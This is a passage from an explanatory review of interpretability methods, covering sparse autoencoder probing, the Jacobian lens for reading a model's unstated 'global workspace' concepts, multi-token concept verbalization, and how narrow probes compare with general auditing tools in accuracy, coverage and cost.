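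The comparisons with probes mostly concern targets that researchers had already chosen. Researchers can also use a dictionary to find out what to look for, as Goodfire did when it discovered that its Alzheimer's classifier relied on the length of DNA fragments. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, written by the team that ran the broader comparison, accepts that a future form of sparse autoencoder may prove useful but warns against concluding that current ones are great.

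### Structure that every subject might share

General methods would be more likely to succeed if models organised their knowledge in a recognisable way across subjects. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (July 2026) describes evidence for such a structure in Claude. The name comes from a theory about the brain, in which a person can describe, control and reason with only a small part of the brain's activity. Anthropic describes Claude's workspace as holding internal thoughts that don't appear in the model's output.

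The researchers found the workspace with a technique called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. The logit lens, described earlier, treats an activation from a middle layer as if it came from the last layer. The J-lens first takes into account what the remaining layers usually do to it:

p = softmax(U · norm(J · h)),

where h is the activation and J is a matrix of average effects. Each number in J estimates how much a small change in one number at the middle layer changes one number at the last layer, averaged over many texts and over the current and later tokens. Suppose the later layers usually move whatever is in the first number to the second. The logit lens would match an activation of (1, 0) to a word that depends on the first number, whereas the J-lens would match it to a word that depends on the second.

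The J-lens produces a short, changing list of words for concepts that the model is using but has not stated. In an outside commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) note that the workspace lies in a band of middle layers. An auditor could therefore search those layers without first choosing a topic. But the J-lens looks for concepts that the model is ready to put into words. A model may also use knowledge that never enters the workspace, much as people keep their balance without being able to explain how.

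The basic J-lens can only read single tokens, so it might show "black" when the concept is "black hole". *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) extends it to phrases by having the model complete the lens's suggestions into candidate concepts, then scoring each candidate against the activation. In one example, a model gave the same answer to a consistent puzzle and a contradictory one, but for the contradictory puzzle the method found "contradiction between the statements".

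Gong and colleagues tested the method on five open models with 2,400 sentences that each depended on an unnamed concept, as "event horizon" depends on "black hole". The J-lens ranked the right concept among its top ten readings in at least one layer of the band for 37% of the sentences, and another lens did so for 55%. When they added the right concept to the candidates, success rose to between 80% and 99%, depending on the model and the lens. Much of the difficulty was therefore in generating the right concept rather than recognising it. An investigator who knows the subject well could help by supplying candidates.

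In autumn 2026, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, if a neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. If these results hold widely, researchers may not need to train a dictionary first, although a concept can still be spread over many neurons.

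### Accuracy, coverage and cost

No study seems to have directly compared the two approaches on the same model and questions, with similar effort on each. For example, nobody appears to have compared an activation verbalizer's descriptions of Othello-GPT's board with the results of probes built for that purpose. The nearest comparisons favour narrow methods. Poulis and colleagues' probe for lists of five cities did much better than one trained on shorter lists, and Orgad and colleagues' probes worked best on tasks that needed the same skill as their training tasks. But these comparisons measure the benefit of training on the right examples, not the benefit of knowing a domain's rules.

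A narrow probe needs little computation, but someone has to label the examples and may first have to work out the domain's structure. Training an oracle takes hours, after which an auditor can ask it about any subject.

A targeted probe is the obvious choice for a company that has labelled examples and wants to detect one thing, such as harmful intent, in millions of conversations. A developer who wants to know what else a model learned during retraining can start by subtracting the original model's activations from the retrained model's. An auditor who doesn't know what to look for needs a method with wide coverage, such as a verbalizer, the J-lens or a feature dictionary. If that method turns up something suspicious, the auditor can build a narrower test for it, as Goodfire did when it measured DNA fragments directly.

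Choosing a method is harder for questions that nobody can check. A targeted probe needs labels that nobody can supply, and a general truth probe may not transfer to these questions. Domain knowledge can still help, because people often know rules that an answer must obey even when they don't know the answer. For example, engineers might be unable to tell whether a model's design for an unusual bridge is safe, but they know that the forces on a bridge at rest must balance. They could check a reading of the model's internal calculations against that rule, much as researchers can check a reading of an Othello board by counting the discs.
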